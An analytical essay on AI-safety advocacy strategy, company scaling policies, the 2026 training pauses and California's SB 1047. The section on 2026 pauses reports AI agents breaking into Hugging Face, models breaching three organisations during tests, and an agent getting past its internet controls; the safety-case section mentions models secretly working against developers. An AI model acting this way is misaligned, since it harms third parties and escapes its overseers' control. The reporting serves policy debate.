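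The charge that companies want favourable rules is harder to answer than the charge of hype, because it fits what happened. A large company can afford audits and licences that a small competitor can't. One reader commenting on Newport's post thought regulation would add little to the barrier to entry, as the cost of computing power already keeps almost everyone out. Another replied that anybody with money can buy computing power, whereas complying with complicated rules takes specialists. A sincere moderate and a cynical incumbent would make the same request, so the request alone is not enough to tell them apart. The drafting is better evidence, and the threshold in Anthropic's own proposal to Congress, which Quartz (2026) reported as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, would exempt most small developers.

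The companies usually defend themselves by pointing to the race. Marks said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei gave the Senate a similar answer in 2023, saying that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, though he also cited the benefits of AI and the need for powerful models in safety research. This explains why a worried company might not stop on its own, but not why it would ask governments for little, since a law binding all the competitors would get it out of the race. That gives it a strong reason to want strict rules, at least if it thinks other countries would follow them.

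According to Mondaq, the British Labour MP Darren Jones argued after Hubinger's post that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine.

### The charge of dishonesty

Some campaigners conclude from the same mismatch that the fear is real and the modest request is misleading. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) described an argument they kept hearing from people in AI safety. According to this argument, stopping would be good but is infeasible, and an extreme proposal would make officials take the feasible ones less seriously. People who argued this way concluded that it is best to say only what is tactically useful while avoiding outright lies.

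Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads people to false beliefs. They also complained that when they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. Colleagues who privately wanted to stop but publicly endorsed something weaker made them look more isolated than they were. They wanted funders and safety researchers to announce together that in a sane world general AI development would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

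Leahy and Alfour's most popular critic on the EA Forum objected to the word "lying". A campaigner who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass, the critic argued, and she is being honest as long as she doesn't hide that she would prefer $20. Another commenter wondered whether most people at the funders and companies believed the sentence that Leahy and Alfour wanted them to sign. If they didn't, demanding candour from them would mean treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had moved to Washington agreed that people who hide their full views make it harder for others to be honest, and said she had once made a similar speech. Since the move, though, she had become more sympathetic to people working with government, and the talk of cowardice seemed off to her.

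The minimum-wage reply works only if the campaigner mentions the $20. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop company scaling policies, for what they called the loudest silence. On the same day, Christiano published his view that a long, worldwide, properly enforced pause, including on some computing hardware, would cut the risk significantly, but that the world wasn't united enough to adopt one without clearer evidence of danger. He expected a pause in the West alone to have mixed effects, because hardware would keep accumulating and some development would move to places with laxer rules. In the meantime, he wanted governments to adopt domestic regulation that would often cause temporary pauses. Readers could therefore see which policy he preferred and why he was asking for his second choice.

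Soares, of MIRI, thinks that lawmakers notice the mismatch too. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalled advising the people drafting California's SB 1047 to be explicit about extinction. They chose milder language, and after the governor's veto one of them told him that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China, and J.D. Vance as protection for the big technology companies. Soares took this as a sign that politicians thought they were dealing with ordinary industry regulation. He wrote that the request for annual reports seemed "fishy", and asked why people would propose them if they believed everyone was going to die.

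Soares had some evidence that frankness works. He had urged the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds, but they would say only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official said he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also sought endorsements for their book from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, and one gave a qualified statement.

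This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Praising a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a bill, and Soares reported that most elected officials declined to comment and that no member of Congress who liked the book in private would endorse it in public. He also conceded that he and his friend had each read the fate of SB 1047 as support for what they already thought. The friend added that frankness working in 2025 didn't prove it would have worked in 2023. Still, the anecdotes make it doubtful that saying "extinction" ruins a private meeting, and ControlAI's use of the word with British MPs is a bigger test. Neither shows whether a ban would get more votes than an audit.

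### Why a worried person might ask for little

One reply to both the sceptics and the campaigners appeals to uncertainty. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it will probably be avoided, and may also be unsure whether a particular ban would help. The low probability is a poor reason for doing little, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. Doubt about the remedy is a better reason. Christiano's doubts about a pause in the West alone are an example, and they apply more to a national ban than to a treaty.

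Another reason to ask for moderate measures first is sequencing. Amodei told the Senate that long-term risks were too abstract for policymakers to approach directly, and that it might be best to start with more imminent dangers that would "serve as practice". This is Levin's ratchet with an extra benefit, because officials would learn to test models before they urgently needed to. The plan was reasonable in 2023, but it has a poor record in Congress, and in June 2026 Anthropic was still asking Congress to make independent testing mandatory. Coxon says his colleagues worry about the end of this decade, which leaves little time for practice.

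A third reply is division of labour. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) writes that some of the difference between him and the radicals is just specialisation. He works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops ways of limiting the damage AI systems could do, and spends his time on cheap precautions that companies might adopt. He is excited about many radical projects and can imagine joining one. His modest requests do not hide how worried he is, since he describes the AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

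Shlegeris's main argument is about how the work affects a person's thinking. AI company staff know the subject, so they will notice if he bluffs and can attack a weak step in his argument, and he often learns something from them. He makes specific requests and sees whether people act on them. A campaigner for radical change has to get the attention of politicians and the public, who know much less and engage only briefly, so she can get away with sloppy reasoning for years. Shlegeris adds that none of this shows that the moderates' strategy is right.

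Yudkowsky replied that people who value sounding moderate end up with moderate beliefs. He cited past work from Open Philanthropy that put the median date for human-level AI at about 2050, and another report that put the risk at 5%. Others pointed out that some of his details were wrong, and one commenter noted that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate tactics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a critic compared Shlegeris to someone who looks for his keys near a streetlight because he can see better there, arguing that moderates get better feedback partly because they ask easier questions. Another warned that it is hard to think badly of people you like and see every week, which he considered the most basic reason regulators side with the companies they regulate.

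Shlegeris's argument doesn't apply neatly to disclosure laws. Someone asking Congress for incident reports faces the same busy, poorly informed audience as someone asking for a ban. Shlegeris thinks people pushing for small changes in government keep many of the benefits, provided the officials they talk to know the subject well, which describes a standards agency better than a senator.

### When a ban is the better request

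Whether a worried person should ask for a ban or a modest law depends partly on how much each would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how likely each is to pass. Suppose an advocate has time to ask for only one. The modest law would cut the risk by 5% of its current level and has a 50% chance of passing, while a ban would cut it by 60%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

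If the risk with no law is *r*, asking for the modest law removes 0.50 × 0.05 × *r* on average, or 2.5% of the risk. Asking for a ban with a chance *p* of passing removes *p* × 0.60 × *r* on average. The ban is the better request when *p* is greater than 0.025 ÷ 0.60, or about 4.2%.

The size of the risk cancels out of the comparison, so on these figures someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should make the same request if they agree about the politics. This is a problem for the sceptics, who infer disbelief from a modest request. Hubinger could believe everything in his post and still ask for audits if he thought a ban had a 2% chance of happening.

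The threshold rises with how much the modest law cuts the risk. If disclosure cuts it by only 1%, a ban is the better request at any chance above 0.8%. If audits cut it by 15%, the ban needs a chance above 12.5%. Levin thought a 2% chance at the policy that would work might be worth taking if time was short. That is worse than the modest law if the law cuts the risk by 5%, but better if the law cuts it by less than 2.4%. Akash suspects that the two sides' real disagreement is over how much the mild measures achieve, and that looks right here.

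How much is worth giving up depends on the size of the risk. A ban would mean losing or delaying medicines, growth and other benefits, and these losses are the same whether the risk turns out to be large or small. To compare them with the risk, suppose people would consider the ban's losses as bad as an extra 2 percentage points of risk, and the modest law's as bad as an extra 0.01 points. Society bears the losses only if the measure passes.

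| Risk with no law | Net gain if the modest law passes (points) | Net gain if the ban passes (points) | Chance at which the ban becomes the better request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | −1.4 | never |
| 5% | 0.24 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 4.0 | 6.1% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 10.0 | 5.0% |

Below a risk of about 3.3%, the ban does more harm than good, so it isn't worth requesting however likely it is to pass. As the risk rises, the cost matters less, and the chance of passing needed to make the request worthwhile falls towards 4.2%. Whether someone's objections fit their risk estimate is a fairer test of sincerity than the size of their request. Someone who puts the risk above 10% can object that a ban won't pass or won't work, but will struggle to argue that it costs too much. Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The first objection is about politics, but the second needs an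 argument that a pause would fail to reduce the risk or would create other risks.

The comparison so far assumes that neither request affects the other's chances. In practice, different groups make both requests at once, and they disagree mostly about how one affects the other. Suppose a campaign for a ban provokes a backlash that lowers the modest law's chance of passing from 50% to 40%. On average, this forgoes a reduction of 0.5% of the risk, which the campaign makes up for if the ban's own chance is above roughly 0.8%. If the campaign instead shifts the Overton window and raises the modest law's chance to 60%, it is worth running even if the ban can never pass.

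A modest law can also make a ban less likely. A law that removes 5% of the risk would have to lower the ban's chance by more than 8.3 percentage points to do more harm than good. On these figures, people who give a ban a 3% chance have no reason to worry about this, because the law can't lower that chance by more than 3 points. People who think a disaster could soon raise the chance to 30% have good reason to worry. If the law removes only 1% of the risk, it does net harm once it lowers the ban's chance by 1.7 points.

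## Company scaling policies and the charge of legitimising the race

Campaigners who fear that a modest law would make a ban less likely have the same fear about rules that AI companies write for themselves. A scaling policy is a developer's published promise to add safeguards, or to stop, when its models reach stated capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, had helped develop the approach it used. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year.

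### How a scaling policy works

The company first sets a threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to build a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability and decides in advance which safeguards a model with it would need. For biological weapons, these are filters that block dangerous answers and enough security to stop criminals stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are missing, the company promises not to release it. Under a stricter policy, it also promises to stop training more capable models.

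Because a model improves during training, the warning has to come before the model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, staff would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. They would set the warning level so that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below that level at one test would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous, as long as its abilities grew fairly smoothly with compute.

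The margin helps less once training has finished, because people keep finding better ways to prompt a model and better tools to connect to it. One EA Forum commenter wanted companies to keep testing their strongest models even during a pause and to withdraw any that outsiders had pushed past a threshold, though a company can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections its policy required, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The protections were ready, so the company didn't have to pause.

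### The argument of autumn 2023

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, argued that campaigners for a pause were doing useful work but had no coherent policy to offer. He wanted them to demand good responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which he saw as a practical way of getting a pause when one was needed. When a critic said that he would like the idea better if its supporters also welcomed a moratorium, licensing or a global cap on computing power, Hubinger replied that he did welcome them.

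Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and whose wife is Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're not ready* that he would pause frontier development worldwide if it were up to him. He would allow it to resume in small steps, each taken only once it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, and he thought the series of pauses might last decades. But he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, and he regarded scaling policies as a good compromise with people who worried less than he did.

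During a week of debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI, one contributor argued more fully for a conditional pause. If companies paused later, safety researchers would have more powerful models to study, and clearer evidence of danger would lead the public to accept a longer pause. Few people would object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The contributor conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, but didn't expect the leading companies to game a conditional one soon, partly because OpenAI had promised that summer to devote a team and a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

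The same contributor opposed campaigning for a pause among the general public, arguing that a campaigner can get only about five words across. The public would therefore demand a blanket pause, and companies would do whatever safety work looked good. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams. Governments, too, might choose measures that looked good, much as environmental campaigns have led them to ban plastic straws. Critics of scaling policies also worried about safety work done for show, but they blamed companies' promises rather than public pressure.

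Simeon Campos, who runs the French risk-management non-profit SaferAI, was among the sharpest of these critics. He compared the policies with standard practice in other industries and found that the companies had not said how much risk they would accept. He also objected to the name, because "responsible scaling" assumes that the company will keep scaling. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", because Anthropic had not yet worked out its safeguards for the most dangerous models.

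A commenter on Hubinger's post feared that policymakers would get a misleadingly good impression of scaling policies. Another expected the demand for concrete proposals to produce "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". Leahy and Alfour accused colleagues of lying and gave scaling policies as their newest example.

Anthropic did deliver some of what it had promised. Hubinger later pointed out that its policy specified the thresholds for the next level of danger, and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and found that the model did not reach them.

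Christiano thought that companies adopting scaling policies made effective regulation more likely. Unusually, he also said he would have significant reservations about the approach if he believed it made regulation harder. Critics could therefore challenge him on how governments respond to company promises, rather than on anyone's motives.

### The charge, step by step

The charge of legitimising the race combines three claims. A weak rule reassures officials and voters that somebody is handling the problem. They demand less as a result, so stronger rules lose support. Companies then cite the weak rule when they oppose a stricter one.

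The signal these policies send is the easiest of their effects to test. A researcher could describe scaling policies to some legislative staff and not to others, then ask both groups how well anyone was controlling the risk. Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what people conclude when a company restrains itself. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of firms that would use it for defence. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took this as evidence that no government mandate had been necessary.

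But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, called the same decision a reminder that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed licensing and wanted a light touch, but concluded in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos showed laissez-faire was unlikely to work. The readers who felt reassured apparently already distrusted regulation, so the decision may have changed few minds.

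Showing that demand for strong rules fell is harder, because that would require evidence that support dropped, or grew more slowly, where companies had promised more. Support has plainly grown since 2023. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing even before the summer's incidents. This doesn't refute the charge, since support might have grown faster without the companies' promises, but it means any calming effect was smaller than the alarm from everything else.

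Promises can also increase demand for law when companies break them. Anthropic withdrew one of its voluntary commitments. Nine months later, in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported.

Company scaling policies matter as political cover only if somebody with the power to block a rule accepts them as an excuse. AEI's argument shows that opponents of regulation can use that excuse, but President Trump's main reasons for resisting strict rules have been speed and competition with China, and he would have those reasons whatever the companies had promised. The voluntary accord he signed with six technology companies in September 2026 fits the charge better, because he presented it as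 self-policing when many legislators wanted binding rules.

A company's safety policy could speed up the race without affecting any law, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. Anthropic calls its strategy a race to the top. It aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to use competition for staff and customers to make rivals copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this works to some extent. But he argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have any influence, which also gives its rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence. He considers that a poor trade when the "top" is still inadequate.

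### The lost pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, the company would not hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised to publish risk reports and safety roadmaps instead.

This is the best evidence for the critics of 2023, since only the promise to stop made a scaling policy a kind of pause. Defenders saw it as an advantage that a company gives up nothing at first under a conditional pause. The company has to make a sacrifice later, when it has more revenue to lose and its rivals are close behind, and by then it can rewrite a policy that nobody else enforces.

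Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work within months. The dates below come from their announcements and press reports. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" danger level |
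| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past its internet controls |
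| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training its next model, from November to January | The company wanted better security and alignment |

Only the first of these looks like a scaling policy working. OpenAI's policy defines the Critical level and ties it to safeguards during development, and the company restricted work on Astra when it could no longer rule that level out. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. A defender would say OpenAI followed the policy as designed, pausing until it had the safeguards and then continuing. A critic would point out that less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release of the most dangerous model the company had made.

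The next three followed incidents, not thresholds. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's attacks happened during research and testing, before outsiders had access to the models. Scaling policies mostly concern what a model can do and whether it is safe to release, so they were little help with a badly designed test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that the company also thought the old ones were inadequate.

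Anthropic paused in August after it had dropped its pledge, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for the pause. Any company whose agents had attacked strangers would have had strong reasons to stop, including legal exposure. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. The policies may still have helped indirectly, because the companies that wrote them employed people who knew how to test for danger and had already discussed when to stop. Testing that idea would require comparing these companies with a developer that had a similar incident but no policy.

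Anthropic's delay to its next model is the hardest to judge. Amodei said that no security incident had caused it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one, so Anthropic is the only source for both. Anthropic's newest products still came out on schedule. But the company had also disclosed the delay, of more than a month, in the prospectus for its November stock market listing. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the blogger accepts that something was delayed.

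Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence that investors saw the delay as good publicity.

### Approving models one at a time

The charge that scaling policies legitimise a race also applies to governments that approve models. Westover and Sheffield warn about a "stamp of approval" in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), an essay that Common Dreams credits to both. They oppose a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it, and must halt development if the auditors are unconvinced.

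The company's argument to the auditors is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Airlines and nuclear operators already use safety cases. The scheme resembles a scaling policy in which auditors, rather than the company, assess the company's work.

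Westover argues that auditors' approval should not be the only safeguard, even if auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would do direct harm. A company that stops just short of a dangerous model still has a recipe that spies can steal, he says, and AI companies have poor security. Rivals and foreign governments will also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. Stopping now proves that a company is serious and leaves more time for negotiation. He compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

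Real auditors would have no such box, and Westover thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, what a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model would look like. An auditor might be 80% sure that a model was not secretly working against its developers and have no way to become much surer, since a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. The auditor would then have to decide based on impressions while the companies pressed for approval. Westover expects the auditors to give in, leading to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

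Westover gives reasons for that prediction but no cases. Auditors could also err the other way, for instance by asking for proof, as Russell does, and Westover himself lists the risk that the scheme would pause development for too long. His objection that regulators might favour some companies over others seems the most secure, because it follows from the vagueness of the standard and doesn't depend on guessing which way auditors would err.

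He prefers rules that leave less to judgement. A law could forbid companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for such research at a tenth of its end-of-2026 level. He sees these as a stopgap while governments try to negotiate an international ban. In August, his colleagues had argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and any models they stole would be less advanced.

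### What an enforceable pause would need

Supporters of approval powers reply that a government cannot enforce any pause unless the law lets it stop a company. In the United States, that authority has to come from Congress, according to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study that cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting dangerous research.

Events in June 2026 support the reply. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government could therefore stop a company briefly, but it used a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, and companies had no published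 standard for when the restrictions would end. A pause of several years would need firmer support.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to build their capacity, they will probably have missed the best time to act. Leicht (2026) thinks an outright pause would be a blunder, but in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* expects governments to try to slow AI anyway and to adopt a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

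The reply proves slightly less than its supporters claim. To enforce a pause, a government needs to know who is training what, and it needs inspectors, penalties and the legal power to forbid training. An approval system would supply all of these, but so would Westover's cap on computing power, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe. Case-by-case approval is therefore only one way to use the power to inspect and forbid that a pause requires. California's governor recommended both kinds of rule in the autumn, according to Wiblin. Independent evaluators would monitor the companies continuously, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or limit the computing power that companies use to have AI do AI research. The recommendations are not yet law.

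Much also depends on whether companies may proceed when the regulator is silent. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them, as with new medicines, and warns that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. A licence that companies need before training can turn into a pause. But if they may proceed unless the regulator objects, the regulator has to prove danger with the same immature science that Westover distrusts, and a stamp of approval becomes much more likely.

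However, a strict default may be open to legal challenge. *Governing AI R&D* identifies procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, as a possible obstacle to approval regulation. A company that the government refuses individually can usually demand a hearing, while a cap on the whole industry generally gives no company that right.

Christiano, who defended scaling policies in 2023 partly because he thought they would lead to regulation, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and recently led safety work at the US government's AI testing agency. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow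 down later. Westover also wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment during a slowdown. Both want something like the systems that approval would require, and neither wants companies to continue at full speed while governments build them.

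## California's SB 1047: a strong bill, its amendments and its veto

A scaling policy binds only the company that writes it. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol much like a scaling policy, follow it, and answer to the state if they didn't. Three advocacy groups helped to shape the bill and campaigned for it as its sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the extinction statement.

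### The February and August texts

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) asked developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability". Such a capability would make it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or through crimes the model committed on its own.

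A developer that could exclude this had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a protocol, test the model after training and certify their compliance every year. They also could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

That last duty was the closest SB 1047 came to a pause. It applied to one company and one model at a time, and the company judged the risk itself, although the state could sue it for judging badly. By August, legislators had replaced the duty with a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but a company could still train and evaluate such a model (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

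| | As introduced in February | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with similar performance | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, and some costly modified versions |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives on computers that "a person" holds or controls | Training, plus the copies and derivatives that the developer controls |
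| State body | A new Frontier Model Division to write standards, accredit auditors and charge fees | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve rules from an existing agency |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of its training compute, then 30% |
| Enforcement before harm | Fines for any violation, but court orders only after harm or an imminent risk | Court orders for any violation, but fines only after harm, theft or an imminent risk |
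| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol would prevent catastrophe | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |

Under the August version, fines for a model that used $500 million of compute could still reach $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

The bill's rule on enforcement before harm is easy to misstate because the legislature nearly reversed it. In August the legislature removed the power to fine a company that had broken the law without hurting anybody, but let the attorney general ask a court to make the company comply. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, wrongly told readers that the attorney general could seek such an order only after a disaster. Levin had warned that strict proposals need a lot of explaining.

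The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably mattered more than it sounds. Reasonable assurance concerns the result, whereas reasonable care is the ordinary negligence test of what a careful company would have done. Judges could compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so a company that took the usual precautions would have had a good defence even after a catastrophe. The legal standard might therefore have been weak if the industry's usual precautions were inadequate.

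### Who asked for the concessions

Wiener began softening the text early. The 8 April version protected a developer that had certified a model in good faith and turned out to be wrong, if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The 16 April version renamed the certificate a "limited duty exemption", which sounded less like a guarantee of safety.

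The June amendments addressed two complaints. Startups feared that the bill would reach them as computing became cheaper, so Wiener added the $100 million floor and told Transformer he wanted the bill to be "light touch". Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, pointed out that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The amended text exempted those copies from the shutdown duty, as MultiState explained in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Mowshowitz, who wanted regulation, reviewed the new clauses in a post titled *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

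Legislators also made the bill stricter in places. For the hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption, so that all covered developers would have the same full duties. It also added compulsory outside audits, initially set to begin in 2028, and let the state update the compute threshold from 2027. The committee's staff rejected several claims about the bill, writing that it did not license AI or ban models above a certain size, and that downloaded open models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

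The AI company Anthropic made the most detailed request. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes it listed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the bill. It wanted the state to require a safety protocol without prescribing its contents, and to punish companies mainly for lying about their protocols or for causing a catastrophe through bad ones. This would make the Frontier Model Division unnecessary. Anthropic also wanted to delete the rules on pricing computing power and AI models, and the requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

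On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee granted about half of these requests. It removed the division, the pricing rules and the penalty of perjury from the bill, limited fines to cases of harm or imminent risk, and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. It kept the duty on cloud companies, the broad whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

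The committee also made a concession on fine-tuning (training an existing model further). According to the sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that threshold.

| Date in 2024 | Concession | Who wanted it | Their position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
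| June | $100 million cost floor | Startups and their investors | The investor Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill in August |
| June | No duty to shut down other people's copies | Open-source developers | Meta, the largest company releasing open models, still objected in August |
| 15 August | No new division, no perjury, fines only after harm or imminent risk | Anthropic | Cautiously favourable, without a formal endorsement |
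| 15 August | $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Anthropic and open-source developers | As above for each |

On 21 August Anthropic wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new text was halfway between the old bill and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. It said it was not certain of this and listed its remaining concerns, including court orders issued before any harm had occurred. This was the biggest change of position that the amendments produced. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said that month that California should probably pass the bill, but he had not asked for any of the changes. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead.

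Some politicians stayed opposed despite the concessions. In a letter of 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they thanked Wiener and the Assembly for adding flexibility and clarity but said the bill's "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. Amending a bill's details won't win over people who reject its whole approach.

### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May. The amended version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office list these votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, probably because members can add or change their votes after the count.

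The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one to nine as it got weaker. The concessions didn't necessarily cause the increase, because a bill's first vote in the chamber where it starts often attracts little attention, and by August the industry had spent months lobbying. But the concessions weren't enough to offset that lobbying.

California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, which takes 54 votes in the Assembly. The bill had received 48, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years. The outcome therefore depended on Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September.

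In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. It relied on computing power and cost, but he argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to imposing strict standards on a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed.

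Newsom rejected two of the industry's favourite arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors must face clear and severe consequences.

Parts of Newsom's case for the veto are weaker than they look. The final bill required the state to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, and required its audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, whose work he praised. The February version covered models that performed as well as a very large one, however little computing power they used. This came closer to judging models by their abilities, although it would still have missed small, specialised models. Wiener's cost floor, which he added to reassure startups, moved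 the bill further from what Newsom said he wanted.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower disclosure law, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the threshold was decisive. His veto message began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and a governor has obvious reasons not to upset them. In their statement on the veto, the bill's sponsors cited the same figure as a reason to regulate.

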